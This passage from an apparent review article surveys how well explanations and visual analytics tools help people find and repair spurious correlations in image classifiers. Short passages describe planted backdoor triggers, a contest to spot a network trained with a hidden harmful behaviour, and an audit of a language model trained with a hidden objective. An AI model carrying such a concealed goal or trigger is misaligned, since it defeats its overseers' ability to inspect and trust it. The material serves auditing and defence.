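| All five attributes | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |
| Leg position (relevant) | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |

Users of the grid did far better than users of the concepts, who scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Several concept users complained that the highlighting covered the whole animal, so they couldn't tell whether colour, shape or posture mattered. Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, but slight changes in the background misled some of them. Overall, the difference between counterfactuals and the grid was not statistically significant.

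This is encouraging for visual analytics because most of the tools already sort inputs by prediction. But about four in ten users of the grid missed the colour bias, often because they expected every blue animal to be a Peeky and dropped the idea when they saw an exception. The questionnaire also named the five attributes, so participants had to judge whether colour mattered but didn't have to think of it themselves.

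An engineer may also have no images that contain the signal. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested methods that generate images from scratch to trigger a chosen prediction. They planted 12 faults in an image classifier, each tied to a trigger. For example, a smiley emoji made the network predict "bullfrog", and a fork sometimes made it predict "cicada". They showed the generated images to 1,000 people, who tried to pick each trigger from eight options.

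The best methods did better than the 12.5% success rate expected from guessing, but none helped people succeed more than half the time on average. No method worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole image, such as by giving it a wood-grain texture. Like the background blur, these triggers have no distinct object for a person to recognise. Casper and colleagues also tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a trigger, and most struggled to locate it better than an edge detector did. They caution that planted triggers are unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find.

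A follow-up, *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), required entrants to discover four secret triggers without the earlier list of options, using any method they liked. The triggers were everyday objects such as a spoon and a carrot. This task is much closer to the problem of finding an unknown signal.

### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more optimistic conclusion by replacing the person with a trained classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on explanations of new images from the remaining 60 models. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 50% means it did no better than chance.

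The measure comes from information theory. A perfect detector's average error, measured in bits, would be

$$\text{loss} = 1 - D_{JS}(\text{spurious},\, \text{normal})$$

where *D*ⱼₛ, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two kinds of model produce identical distributions of explanations and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. Real detectors were seldom good enough for this to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report plain accuracy.

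The spurious signal was a small square, a stripe or random noise, added to images from two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The ranges below cover all three signals. "Unrelated images" belong to other classes and don't contain the signal, so they give a person the least information.

| Detector's accuracy | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
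|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 72–83% | 59–69% | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 71–86% | 68–87% | 62–84% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 58–65% | 57–72% | 56–64% |

On 3dshapes, the detector could identify a flawed model almost perfectly from maps in which Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of a fault. They conclude that explanations often contain plenty of information about spurious signals, but in a form that people can't perceive.

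They also criticise the earlier measures. In a test with made-up explanations, ideal attribution maps scored 0.991 for cause for concern and 1.000 for known signal, while pure noise scored 0.996 and 0.965. An explanation with no information can therefore look almost as good as a perfect one. Different kinds of explanation also use different scales, so their scores aren't comparable. Detector accuracy avoids both problems.

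The two papers measure different things, and their results are compatible. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations look different and whether people act on them. Cardozo and colleagues asked whether a computer can find any difference after training on labelled examples. Those examples came from models with the same planted signal, so the detector wasn't tested on an unfamiliar signal. An engineer with one suspicious model doesn't have 140 labelled models to learn from about how a hidden stripe changes a map. A harder test would train the detector on models with squares and then apply it to models with stripes. The shapes are also far simpler than X-rays.

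Software may still be able to point people to signals they would miss. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier work in which the same team compared attribution maps for Alzheimer's disease with maps for sex and race, and found that a disease classifier used demographic cues that people couldn't see in the brain scans. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) presents a method that automatically searches a network for features that the network relies on for a class but that seldom occur with that class in unbiased data. Analysts would no longer have to think of the feature themselves, but they would need data free of the bias.

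### Newer tests

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison between warned and unwarned users with an interactive visual analytics tool. Recent work mostly tests explanations or automated methods. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) calls the evidence for saliency maps thin. It reports no known earlier test of whether, after a model moves to a new hospital, explanations catch individual errors better than the model's own confidence.

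People can also overlook a fault that an explanation shows them. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which clinicians diagnosed patients with the help of deliberately biased models. The explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The biased predictions made the clinicians less accurate, and the explanations did not help them regain that accuracy. An engineer auditing the model might have paid more attention to the highlighting than clinicians who were trying to diagnose patients.

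Some researchers have run blind audits, in which investigators know to look for a problem but not what it is. Anthropic trained a language model with a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it. The teams could analyse the training data, examine features from sparse autoencoders and test the model's behaviour. Three of the four uncovered the objective. This is better evidence that investigators can find an undisclosed problem than any of the studies with static maps. However, the teams were researchers who combined several methods, so their success can't be credited to a visual display.

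*Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* sets up a similar contest for image classifiers. One team trains two networks that perform almost identically on ordinary data, but one of them has learned a hidden harmful behaviour from its training data. The opposing team must identify the compromised network with little or no information about the behaviour, using attribution maps among other methods. This task is easier than the engineer's because she seldom has a sound version of her model to compare it with.

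## Measurements of models after repair

ESCAPE, AttributionScanner and VISLIX each include a repair based on what the analyst has marked, and their developers measured models before and after using it. Average accuracy usually rose, but two of the three teams did not report results for the groups the models had failed on, and none compared its repair with an automatic one.

### Removing a concept from the training embeddings

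ESCAPE's repair subtracts a concept's direction, *v*_c, from the embedding *vᵢ* of each selected training image:

$$v_i' = v_i - \frac{v_i \cdot v_c}{\lVert v_c \rVert^2}\, v_c$$

Suppose a photograph of a dog has the embedding (2, 1) and grass has the vector (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Their dot product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, so the repair subtracts 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The new embedding is at right angles to the grass vector, so its similarity to grass is zero.

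The subtraction also damages anything that overlaps with grass. If fur had the vector (1, 0), removing grass would turn it into (0.64, −0.48), which is a fifth shorter and points in a different direction. A classifier that relies on fur to recognise dogs could lose some of that information.

The edited embeddings can affect the model only if its later layers are trained on them again, a step that Ahn and colleagues don't describe. They report these results, where "bias removed" is the fall in the difference between the two classes' concept scores:

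| Data and concept | Images edited | Bias removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed cats and dogs, grass | 200 | 50.7% | 0.918 | 0.932 |
| Skewed cats and dogs, people | 100 | 13% | 0.918 | 0.922 |
| Original cats and dogs, grass | 400 | 10.9% | 0.880 | 0.887 |
| Original cats and dogs, cages | 200 | 12.9% | 0.880 | 0.887 |
| CelebA faces, smiling | 300 | 19.7% | 0.906 | 0.910 |
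| CelebA faces, eyeglasses | 600 | 41.7% | 0.906 | 0.911 |
| Pascal VOC trains and aeroplanes, straight lines | 50 | 49.6% | 0.813 | 0.820 |

Accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points for grass in the skewed data and by 0.4 to 0.7 points elsewhere. When Ahn and colleagues edited randomly selected images instead, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.6 points. The choice of images seems to matter, although some of the random sets were only half the size of the sets they were compared with. Removing an unrelated concept from the grassy photographs, as a further control, would have helped show whether the gain depended on the grass direction itself.

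The gains are also small in absolute terms. Even if half of the 2,600 cat and dog photographs were in the test set, a gain of 1.4 points would be about 18 photographs, and a gain of 0.4 points would be about five.

ESCAPE's chart of the remaining bias doesn't help the analyst predict these gains. Removing 10.9% of the bias for grass in the original photographs raised accuracy by 0.7 points, while removing 41.7% for eyeglasses raised it by 0.5. The bias score falls almost automatically because the subtraction removes the similarity that the score measures. Yet eight of the eleven ESCAPE users in the controlled study chose how many images to edit by finding where the chart's curve flattened.

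The printed formula for the remaining bias also has a reversed sign:

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}}}{D_{\text{before}}}$$

If the repair halves the difference between the classes from 100 to 50, the formula gives 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5. The answer should be 0.5, because half the bias remains. The chart starts at 1.0 and falls, so the software presumably uses the correct version of the formula.

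Removing a direction may not stop a model from using the concept, even when the removal is thorough. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) tests two established methods for erasing a misleading cue from a network's embeddings. The accuracy of a linear classifier at detecting the cue from the embeddings fell from 92.4% to 51.8% with one method and 50.9% with the other, close to guessing. The cue could still influence the network's predictions, because information about it had already mixed with other parts of the representation or survived in a form that a linear classifier can't detect. ESCAPE removes a single direction from only some of the training images, so it probably leaves more of the concept behind.

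### Adding noise to misleading regions

AttributionScanner changes the images themselves. In the slices that the analyst has labelled spurious, it adds random noise to the regions that Grad-CAM highlights:

$$x' = x + m \odot z$$

Here *x* is the image, *m* is the attribution map, *z* is the noise, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.5 and the noise there is 0.3, a weight of 0.9 in the map raises its brightness to 0.77, while a weight of 0.1 raises it to 0.53. Xuan and colleagues then retrain the model on the noisy images so that the misleading region is no longer a reliable clue.

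They measure the result with two accuracies. Core accuracy, *a*_C, is the model's accuracy when noise covers the spurious regions, and spurious accuracy, *a*_S, is its accuracy when noise covers the core regions. A model that relies on the right features should have a high core accuracy and a lower spurious accuracy. Relative core sensitivity (RCS) compares the gap between them with the largest gap possible at the same average:

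$$\text{RCS} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}, \qquad \bar a = \frac{a_C + a_S}{2}$$

If the average accuracy is 0.9, for instance, the gap can't exceed 0.2, because neither accuracy can be above 1. The repaired model of grey hair in CelebA has accuracies of 98.163% and 96.019%. Their average is 0.97091, so the largest possible gap is 2 × (1 − 0.97091) = 0.05818. The actual gap is 0.02144, which gives an RCS of 0.02144 / 0.05818 = 0.3685.

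| Model | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, before repair | 98.03% | 97.21% | 97.62% | 0.0677 |
| CelebA, analysts' labels only | 98.03% | 98.02% | 96.93% | 0.2164 |
| CelebA, labels spread by the software | 98.08% | 98.16% | 96.02% | 0.3685 |
| Waterbirds, before repair | 85.74% | 82.99% | 82.83% | 0.0049 |
| Waterbirds, analysts' labels only | 89.57% | 86.41% | 79.82% | 0.1951 |
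| Waterbirds, labels spread by the software | 90.41% | 87.41% | 77.90% | 0.2740 |

The accuracies printed in the first row give an RCS of about −0.079, not the printed 0.0677. The most likely explanation is that a digit is missing from the core accuracy, which is printed as 97.21170%, since 97.92117% would give exactly the printed RCS. If so, the repair raised core accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point, not almost a full point. The Waterbirds baseline has a smaller error, since its printed accuracies give an RCS of 0.0046. Neither error changes the direction of the results.

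RCS can make a small change look large when accuracy is close to 100%. The 2.1-point gap in the CelebA result gives an RCS of 0.37, but the same gap at an average accuracy of 80% would give 0.05. Clean accuracy on CelebA hardly changed; the printed percentages are consistent with the repaired model classifying 11 more photographs correctly out of 19,867. Few of the celebrities have grey hair, so a model that never predicted it would also score well, and a repair can barely change overall accuracy.

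The Waterbirds result is stronger. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) notes that in the Waterbirds validation and test sets, unlike the training set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. A model that used only the background would therefore get about half the images right. The rise from 85.74% to 90.41% is hard to explain unless the model relied less on backgrounds or got better at recognizing birds. Most of the rise came from the six slices the analysts labelled themselves. Spreading their labels to other slices added less than a percentage point.

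However, the accuracies appear to come from the 1,199 validation images, not the 5,794 test images. In a later comparison of VISLIX with AttributionScanner, Yan and colleagues report that the model was 85.74% accurate on the validation images, which they also used to find slices. If the analysts had inspected the same images, the measurement was not independent of their search.

Xuan and colleagues also use Grad-CAM both to repair the models and to check the repairs. They use it to choose where to add noise, then present Grad-CAM maps of the repaired models, which highlight hair and birds, as further evidence of success. But a repair guided by a faulty map could still produce a more pleasing map. They don't explain how they marked the core and spurious regions for the accuracy tests. If they used Grad-CAM for this, its mistakes would affect the tests too.

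Training on noisy images creates another difficulty, because the model may have learned only to tolerate noise where the core-accuracy test adds it. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), which introduced both the repair and RCS, reports a 7.21% increase in core accuracy from noise alone, but it used region masks that came with its dataset. The birds' outlines are known in Waterbirds, so researchers could run an equally independent test by replacing the background and counting how many predictions change.

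### Retraining on images that resemble the failures

VISLIX changes how often the model trains on images without altering the images themselves. Three experts saved eight slices on which a person detector did badly, including people with horses, people in boats and infants. Yan and colleagues then searched the training data for similar images in two ways. One used BLIP-2 embeddings to select the images closest to the centre of each slice. The other used CLIP to find images that matched the slice's written description.

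For each slice, they collected three times as many training images as the slice contained. They combined the eight collections, copied the images until the set was as large as the original training data, and trained the detector on it for one more pass. As a control, they trained another copy of the detector for one more pass on the original data.

They measured mean average precision, which summarises how precise a detector remains as it finds a larger share of the objects. The last two columns are unweighted averages calculated from their figures for the eight slices:

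| Detector | Mean average precision | Average precision on the slices | Average recall on the slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0.7542 | 0.483 | 0.719 |
| Extra pass, original data | 0.7265 | 0.515 | 0.713 |
| Extra pass, images chosen by embedding | 0.7878 | 0.539 | 0.780 |
| Extra pass, images chosen by description | 0.7845 | 0.567 | 0.776 |

These slice measurements are the best evidence from the three tools that a repair helped where the analyst wanted it to. With images chosen by description, 15 of the 16 measurements improved, and recall on one slice fell slightly, from 0.776 to 0.763. With images chosen by embedding, 15 also improved. The control got worse on seven of the 16 (eight, according to the paper's text), so extra training alone doesn't explain the gains.

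The written descriptions worked about as well as the embeddings, even though experts had disagreed with some of VISLIX's explanations for other detectors. A description can retrieve useful images without giving the right cause of the detector's failure. For example, "people with horses" retrieves the right training photographs whether the horse hides the rider or the detector labels the horse's head as a person.

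But in the control, one extra pass through unchanged data lowered mean average precision by 2.8 points, nearly as much as the repairs raised it. With one run per condition, readers can't tell how much of either change came from chance.

Selecting slices for their poor results creates a further problem, because some of the detector's mistakes on those images were due to chance and almost any retrained detector would tend to do somewhat better on them. This seems to have happened with the control, whose average precision rose by three points on the eight slices but barely changed over all the images. Yan and colleagues could have avoided the problem by measuring the repaired detectors on new photographs of horses, boats and infants.

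VISLIX automatically found 24 slices in the person detector's failures, and experts selected eight of them by hand. The evaluation also didn't test whether this selection mattered. Retraining on images like those in all 24 slices would have shown whether it was worth the experts' time.

### Whether the failing group improved

Neither ESCAPE nor AttributionScanner reports accuracy for the groups that the repair was meant to help. Suppose the classifier in the invented session gained 1.4 points overall, which means it classified 14 more images correctly out of 1,000. If all 14 were cats on grass, accuracy for that group would rise from 40% to 68%. The overall gain would be the same if all 14 were dogs on grass, but the repair would have missed its purpose because the model already recognised those well.

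Researchers who work on automatic repairs usually report worst-group accuracy, which *SAGE* (2026) defines as the lowest test accuracy among all combinations of class and spurious feature. For the invented classifier, the groups are cats and dogs on and off grass, and the worst-group accuracy is 40%.

The measure also reveals harm to other groups. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) describes a repair with an adjustable strength. As the strength increased, the worst group improved until a different group became the worst, because the model still needed the removed feature to recognise that group's members. Similarly, an analyst who removed too much of a model's grass feature might improve its accuracy on cats on lawns but reduce it on dogs on lawns.

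Repeated training runs would make small gains easier to judge. *SAGE* reports averages and standard deviations over three runs. None of the papers on the three visual tools reports variation between runs. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that, for one automatic method on CelebA, average accuracy varied by 0.3 points and worst-group accuracy by 1.3. Variation could easily be larger on 2,600 photographs of cats and dogs.

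### Repairs that don't need an analyst

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) is the usual point of comparison among automatic methods. Ordinary training lowers the average error, but Group DRO concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest error:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell_\theta(x, y) \mid g\right]$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, *g* for a group and ℓ for the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. If dogs on grass have an average loss of 0.1 and cats on grass 1.2, the next adjustment mainly serves the cats. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is cheaper. It keeps most of the network and retrains only the last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group.

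Both methods need group labels. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) describes LFR, which avoids those labels by using the model's loss to choose which examples to sample. The first, third and fourth rows below come from that paper, and the Group DRO figures come from *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*.

| Method on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
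|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.6% | 71.3% |
| AttributionScanner, labels spread by the software | 90.4% | not reported |
| LFR | 91.3% | 86.9% |
| DFR | 92.5% | 88.8% |
| Group DRO | 92.7% | 90.6% |

AttributionScanner's model started from almost the same average as the ordinary model in the first row, and all three automatic methods ended slightly higher than it did. The figures come from different experiments, and AttributionScanner's were probably measured on the validation images, so differences of a point or two mean little. Still, the figures are no evidence that an analyst's involvement produced a better repair on this dataset.

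Newer methods do better still. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 92.5% on Waterbirds. The method generates versions of each photograph with random backgrounds. It first trains the network to represent all versions of a photograph alike. With the generated images but without that first stage, worst-group accuracy was 89.6%.

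A fair comparison would also need to put the same effort into every method. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) describes searching separately for the best training settings for each method on each dataset, which took more than 10,000 hours on high-end graphics cards. Someone comparing a visual tool with Group DRO would have to tune both and count the analyst's time as well.

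The automatic methods have an advantage on Waterbirds because its makers recorded every background, and real datasets rarely come with such labels. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five repairs under harder conditions, with little data, very strong spurious associations and few examples of the failing groups even in the validation set. They ran the four methods that need group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, a method that clusters attribution maps.

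Repairs based on explanations generally did better than Group DRO and DFR. One explanation-based repair projects a concept's direction out of the embeddings, much as ESCAPE does. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent repair. It adds altered images that break the spurious association, and it needs no group labels. Bender helped develop it, so an independent replication would be valuable. SpRAy did poorly with complex features and very small groups. Choosing between models and settings was also unreliable because there were so few minority examples to validate on.

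This suggests a different use for visual tools, in which an analyst labels slices in AttributionScanner, checks the labels that the software spreads, and passes them to Group DRO or DFR. VISLIX comes closest to this, since it combines experts' slices with a reweighting technique from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), a paper about automatic repair. But the evaluation of VISLIX didn't measure how accurate the resulting groups were, or compare the repair with one that used slices found by software alone.

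### Editing the features of a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer another way to remove a concept, often without retraining the model. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tried it on CLIP. They separated the training images by whether the spurious attribute was present and selected the features that were more active when it was:

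$$F = \{\, j : \mathbb{E}[f_j \mid \text{present}] > \mathbb{E}[f_j \mid \text{absent}] + \tau \,\}$$

With a threshold τ of 0.5, the set *F* includes a feature that averages 0.9 on photographs of blond people and 0.2 on the rest. Every feature in *F* is set to zero before CLIP classifies the images.

On CelebA, where CLIP had to tell men from women and blond hair was a misleading cue, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.78% to 81.11%. On Waterbirds it rose from 22.43% to 24.61%. Removing individual neurons in the same way raised it to at most 78.89% on CelebA and had no effect on Waterbirds, so the SAE features isolated the attributes better. But the gains are small. The CelebA percentages would fit a group of 180 photographs, and the improvement would then be six photographs. Joseph and colleagues also chose the best SAE for each of the network's 12 layers.

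Allowing a loss of up to 4% in the other groups produced larger gains. Worst-group accuracy then reached 86.67% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds, where CLIP still misclassified most of the worst group.

Such modest effects may occur partly because networks spread their evidence over many features. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that suppressing a single feature everywhere in an image lowered an aircraft classifier's score for the correct class by only 0.098 on average. Blurring the corresponding part of the image had a much larger effect. A feature can therefore show an analyst which part of an image the model uses, even if deleting the feature is not useful.

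The result of an edit can also depend on which SAE the analyst uses, so two engineers who each delete a "grass" feature could end up with different models. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs on the same vision model from different random starting points and matched their features by direction. Removing a feature and removing its match changed the model's output in nearly the same way for only 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, the layer and the number of features.

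For language models, *SAEBench* (2025) includes a test based on SHIFT, a method in which a person reads the features and deletes the irrelevant ones. The test starts with a classifier that has learned to use both profession and gender when it should use only profession. It scores the repair by how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{repaired}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

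*A*_ideal is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If the biased classifier scores 65%, the repaired one 80% and the ideal one 90%, the repair scores 0.6. This score shows how much of the problem is left, which the gain in accuracy alone does not.

*SAEBench* replaces the person with software that picks the features most useful for predicting gender. The software's choices matched the intended concept well in ratings by both human reviewers and a language model. But the software needs examples labelled by gender, while a person reading the features could recognise those related to gender without labels.

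## Interviews and observation of developers at work

Developers must look for a fault before they can repair it, and in ordinary work nobody tells them that one exists. Researchers have studied what developers do in practice by interviewing them and, less often, by watching them inspect a prepared model.

### Watching data scientists read popular displays

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they often ran into. They built six of these problems into a task, then watched 11 data scientists work through it in a programming notebook.

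The model used records from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Kaur and colleagues had altered some of the records. For example, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which imitates a common way of filling in missing values. The model therefore learned that 38-year-olds are unusually likely to earn a lot, and the chart for age had a spike at 38.

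Each participant used one of two popular tools, assigned at random. Six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which people can plot directly because it adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability of a high income, *x*₁ might be age, *x*₂ might be education, and the tool draws each *f* as a curve. The other five used SHAP, which divides each prediction of a more complicated model among the features. The contributions are easy to misread. A contribution of 0.7 doubles the odds, so it raises a probability from 25% to 40%, not 95%.

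| Problem in the task | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 used for present-day predictions | 10 of 11 |
| Federal employment listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two features | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Too few examples to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

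Kaur and colleagues report that participants found an average of 2.5 problems each, though these counts give 2.6. Even the lower figure overstates how well participants did, because the researchers asked directly whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today, so almost everyone thought about that problem. Participants spotted the four faults that they had to find in the data or charts in only 11 of 44 chances. The scoring was also generous, because any mention of confusion or a need for more testing counted as a success.

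Participants were nevertheless confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One saw the spike at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a separate statistical test on age, got the same answer as SHAP and gave the highest confidence rating. But the test used the same altered records, so it could only reproduce the fault.

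Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the real explanations, and the rest saw versions with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared the most important. People who saw the rearranged versions were less confident that the model was reasonable, which suggests they sensed something wrong. But they were not significantly more likely to voice a suspicion or to rate the model unready for release. Overall, about two-thirds of respondents leaned towards deploying it.

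Depending on the chart, only 2% to 6% of participants accurately described the axis that showed the contributions. About half misunderstood it completely, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions. People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users, so a clearer display seems to help.

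The study used tabular data rather than images, and the survey showed fixed charts of a model that the respondents hadn't built. A developer who had filled in the missing ages herself would probably have recognised the spike. Still, the result is worrying because the participants were the tools' intended users and had tutorials.

One of the 11 people in the notebook study explained part of the difficulty: "If I go in without a hypothesis, it's hard to evaluate" what the tool shows. In *What Did My AI Learn?*, Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) studied how data scientists form such hypotheses. They describe the process as sensemaking, in which people gradually build an explanation from scattered evidence. They designed a tool, AIFinnity, based on this account and asked 10 data scientists to think aloud while using it to choose an image-captioning model. The participants discovered and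 checked various model behaviours, and their reasoning followed the tool's workflow. This supports the account only modestly, because people tend to follow the steps a tool lays out.

### How developers say they look for errors

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, interviewed 18 practitioners from 17 organisations about faults in image models. Each practitioner imagined taking over a model from a departing intern and described how they would decide whether it was ready for release. The model names the room in a photograph to help blind people.

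The researchers supplied the model's accuracy, a confusion matrix and some example images, and they deliberately included several signs of problems. One was that the intern had collected polished photographs from the web, but blind users would take their own. Another was that some living rooms that the model misclassified as bedrooms contained sofas that looked like beds.

Practitioners typically started with the confusion matrix, but the researchers had given them one, so this is weak evidence of what they normally do. Most focused on the most common errors. Two experienced participants preferred the rarest, expecting them to reveal the hardest problems. To explain an error, practitioners looked at attribution maps and at the misclassified images, sometimes beside correctly classified ones.

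The most experienced practitioners examined the contents of the images last, after trying other network designs and training settings. This order is sensible for a badly trained network but delays the discovery of a problem like cats on grass. One participant stops looking at attribution maps once a model reaches 99.9% accuracy, and so would miss a shortcut such as the hospital tag in the X-ray experiments.

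Only six of the 18 interviewees were concerned about unknown unknowns. About three-quarters of those with moderate or high experience discussed searching for hidden faults only after the interviewer prompted them.

Few practitioners planned to test their explanations before acting on them. Most would change the data or the model, retrain the model and see whether it improved. Only three described another kind of test. For example, to check whether the model associates white with kitchens, one practitioner would cover everything in a photograph that isn't white and see whether the probability of "kitchen" rises. Such a test is usually quicker than retraining and more informative, because a retrained model can improve for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis.

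None of the practitioners mentioned using a research tool for visual analytics. The only tool anyone named was TensorBoard, a standard viewer for training runs, and one person used t-SNE to group images. Yet some wanted features that research tools now offer. One wanted to divide 25 misclassified images of dining rooms into groups, such as those with a kitchen in the background, which is close to what VISLIX and VibE do.

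Balayn and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to a lack of awareness. But the least experienced participants couldn't see how they would use attribution maps and other explanations even when shown them, so raising awareness alone probably wouldn't close the gap.

For *Zeno*, Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 people who worked on products such as chatbots, speech software and video streaming. Ten wrote test sets to check suspected failures, and the other eight wanted to but did not. None of the ten used a standard framework, mainly because existing tools didn't support their data or models, so they wrote their own scripts or web pages.

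These practitioners often learned of faults without looking at a chart. Eleven invented inputs to test their models. Twelve worked on teams that received customers' complaints through support staff, usually as single examples or broad descriptions that engineers struggled to reproduce. One team had to replace Google's transcription service because an update stopped it from detecting filler words such as "um", which the team's product needed. A tool that displays embeddings would have been of little use because the team didn't control the model.

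People in other jobs describe similar obstacles. For *fAIlureNotes* (2023), Moore, Liao and Subramonyam interviewed ten user-experience designers, who found it hard and slow to discover a vision model's limitations in advance. *Shared Interest* (2021) reports that a dermatologist and a machine-learning researcher found existing inspection methods tedious and too ad hoc to give them full confidence in the results.

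Interviews like these are good evidence of developers' needs, habits and obstacles, but they can't show whether developers' beliefs about their models are correct. The practitioners who inherited the intern's model never ran it, and an interviewer who hears why a company's chatbot fails can't independently check the explanation. People may also describe a more orderly process than the one they follow.

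For *Using Visual Analytics to Support Artificial Intelligence Development* (2019), Chen, who also led the AnchorViz study, visited a US research institute a few days a week for about eight months and interviewed 13 developers there. Most of them worked on language or question-answering systems.

Chen divides their work into preparing data, getting a first system to run, adjusting its settings, and analysing the results. The second and third stages take most of the effort.

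The developers described mistakes that were easy to make and hard to notice, and changes whose purpose they had forgotten. Their systems often had several interacting parts, such as a question-answering system in which one part analyses the question and another finds the answer. If the second part has adapted to the first part's usual errors, replacing those errors with a few unfamiliar ones can make the whole system worse, even though an analyst who inspects only the first part would see an improvement.

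Some developers also worried that studying one problem closely could take too much time and improve their understanding without improving the system much. Better charts can reduce the time needed, but a developer with a deadline may still reasonably try another setting instead.

### Which tools stay in use

Cabrera, Fu and colleagues used their interviews to design Zeno, a tool for testing many kinds of model. A developer supplies the data and a few Python functions, and Zeno produces an interactive page for viewing examples and measuring performance on slices of the data. The developer can also save a slice as a test, such as requiring at least 70% accuracy on dogs with pointed ears, and rerun it whenever the model changes. In four case studies, practitioners reproduced earlier manual analyses and found new failures in models from their own work.

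The researchers presented Zeno in April 2023. On 5 October that year, the owners archived its public code and directed users to a successor, ZenoHub. Anyone who had built tests on the original had to move them or rely on unmaintained software. The code had 214 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, which indicate interest but not regular use.

Research tools often depend on a small team. Carnegie Mellon University's *Zeno* describes the platform as built and maintained by the university's researchers. Mozilla Foundation's *This is a profile of Zeno, a Mozilla Technology Fund awardee* notes that the project's leader, Alex Cabrera, had the idea during his doctorate. Such a team has more reason to develop new ideas than to maintain old software for outside users.

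Evidence from companies is also limited. For Apple's tool VibE, Yuan and colleagues cite three vision tasks and interviews with experts, which don't show how many engineers use it routinely. Professional data scientists who tried *Gamut*, an interactive viewer for interpreting models, asked to use it in their work. Their request is a better sign than a high usability rating, but it doesn't show that they would still use the tool a year later.

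Only general-purpose tools such as TensorBoard and SHAP have clearly spread, and people may use only part of what they offer. TensorBoard includes the Embedding Projector, for example, but the practitioner who mentioned TensorBoard wanted to look at training curves to see whether the model was memorising its training data.

Wide use also doesn't show that a tool helps people find faults. One of Kaur and colleagues' participants reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right", treating its popularity as a reason to trust the charts without understanding them. Most of the practitioners Balayn and colleagues interviewed used attribution maps to communicate a model's performance to others, including clients. A map can persuade people in a meeting even if it is as uninformative as the maps of watermarked cats and dogs.

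### Viewers for language models and agents

Developers of language models now have interactive viewers too, such as Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the features that sparse autoencoders find. Each feature has a page with an automatically written description, the passages that activate it most, and the words it makes more or less likely. The site offers checks similar to those in ConceptViz, but anyone can open a feature that a researcher has written about and examine it without installing software.

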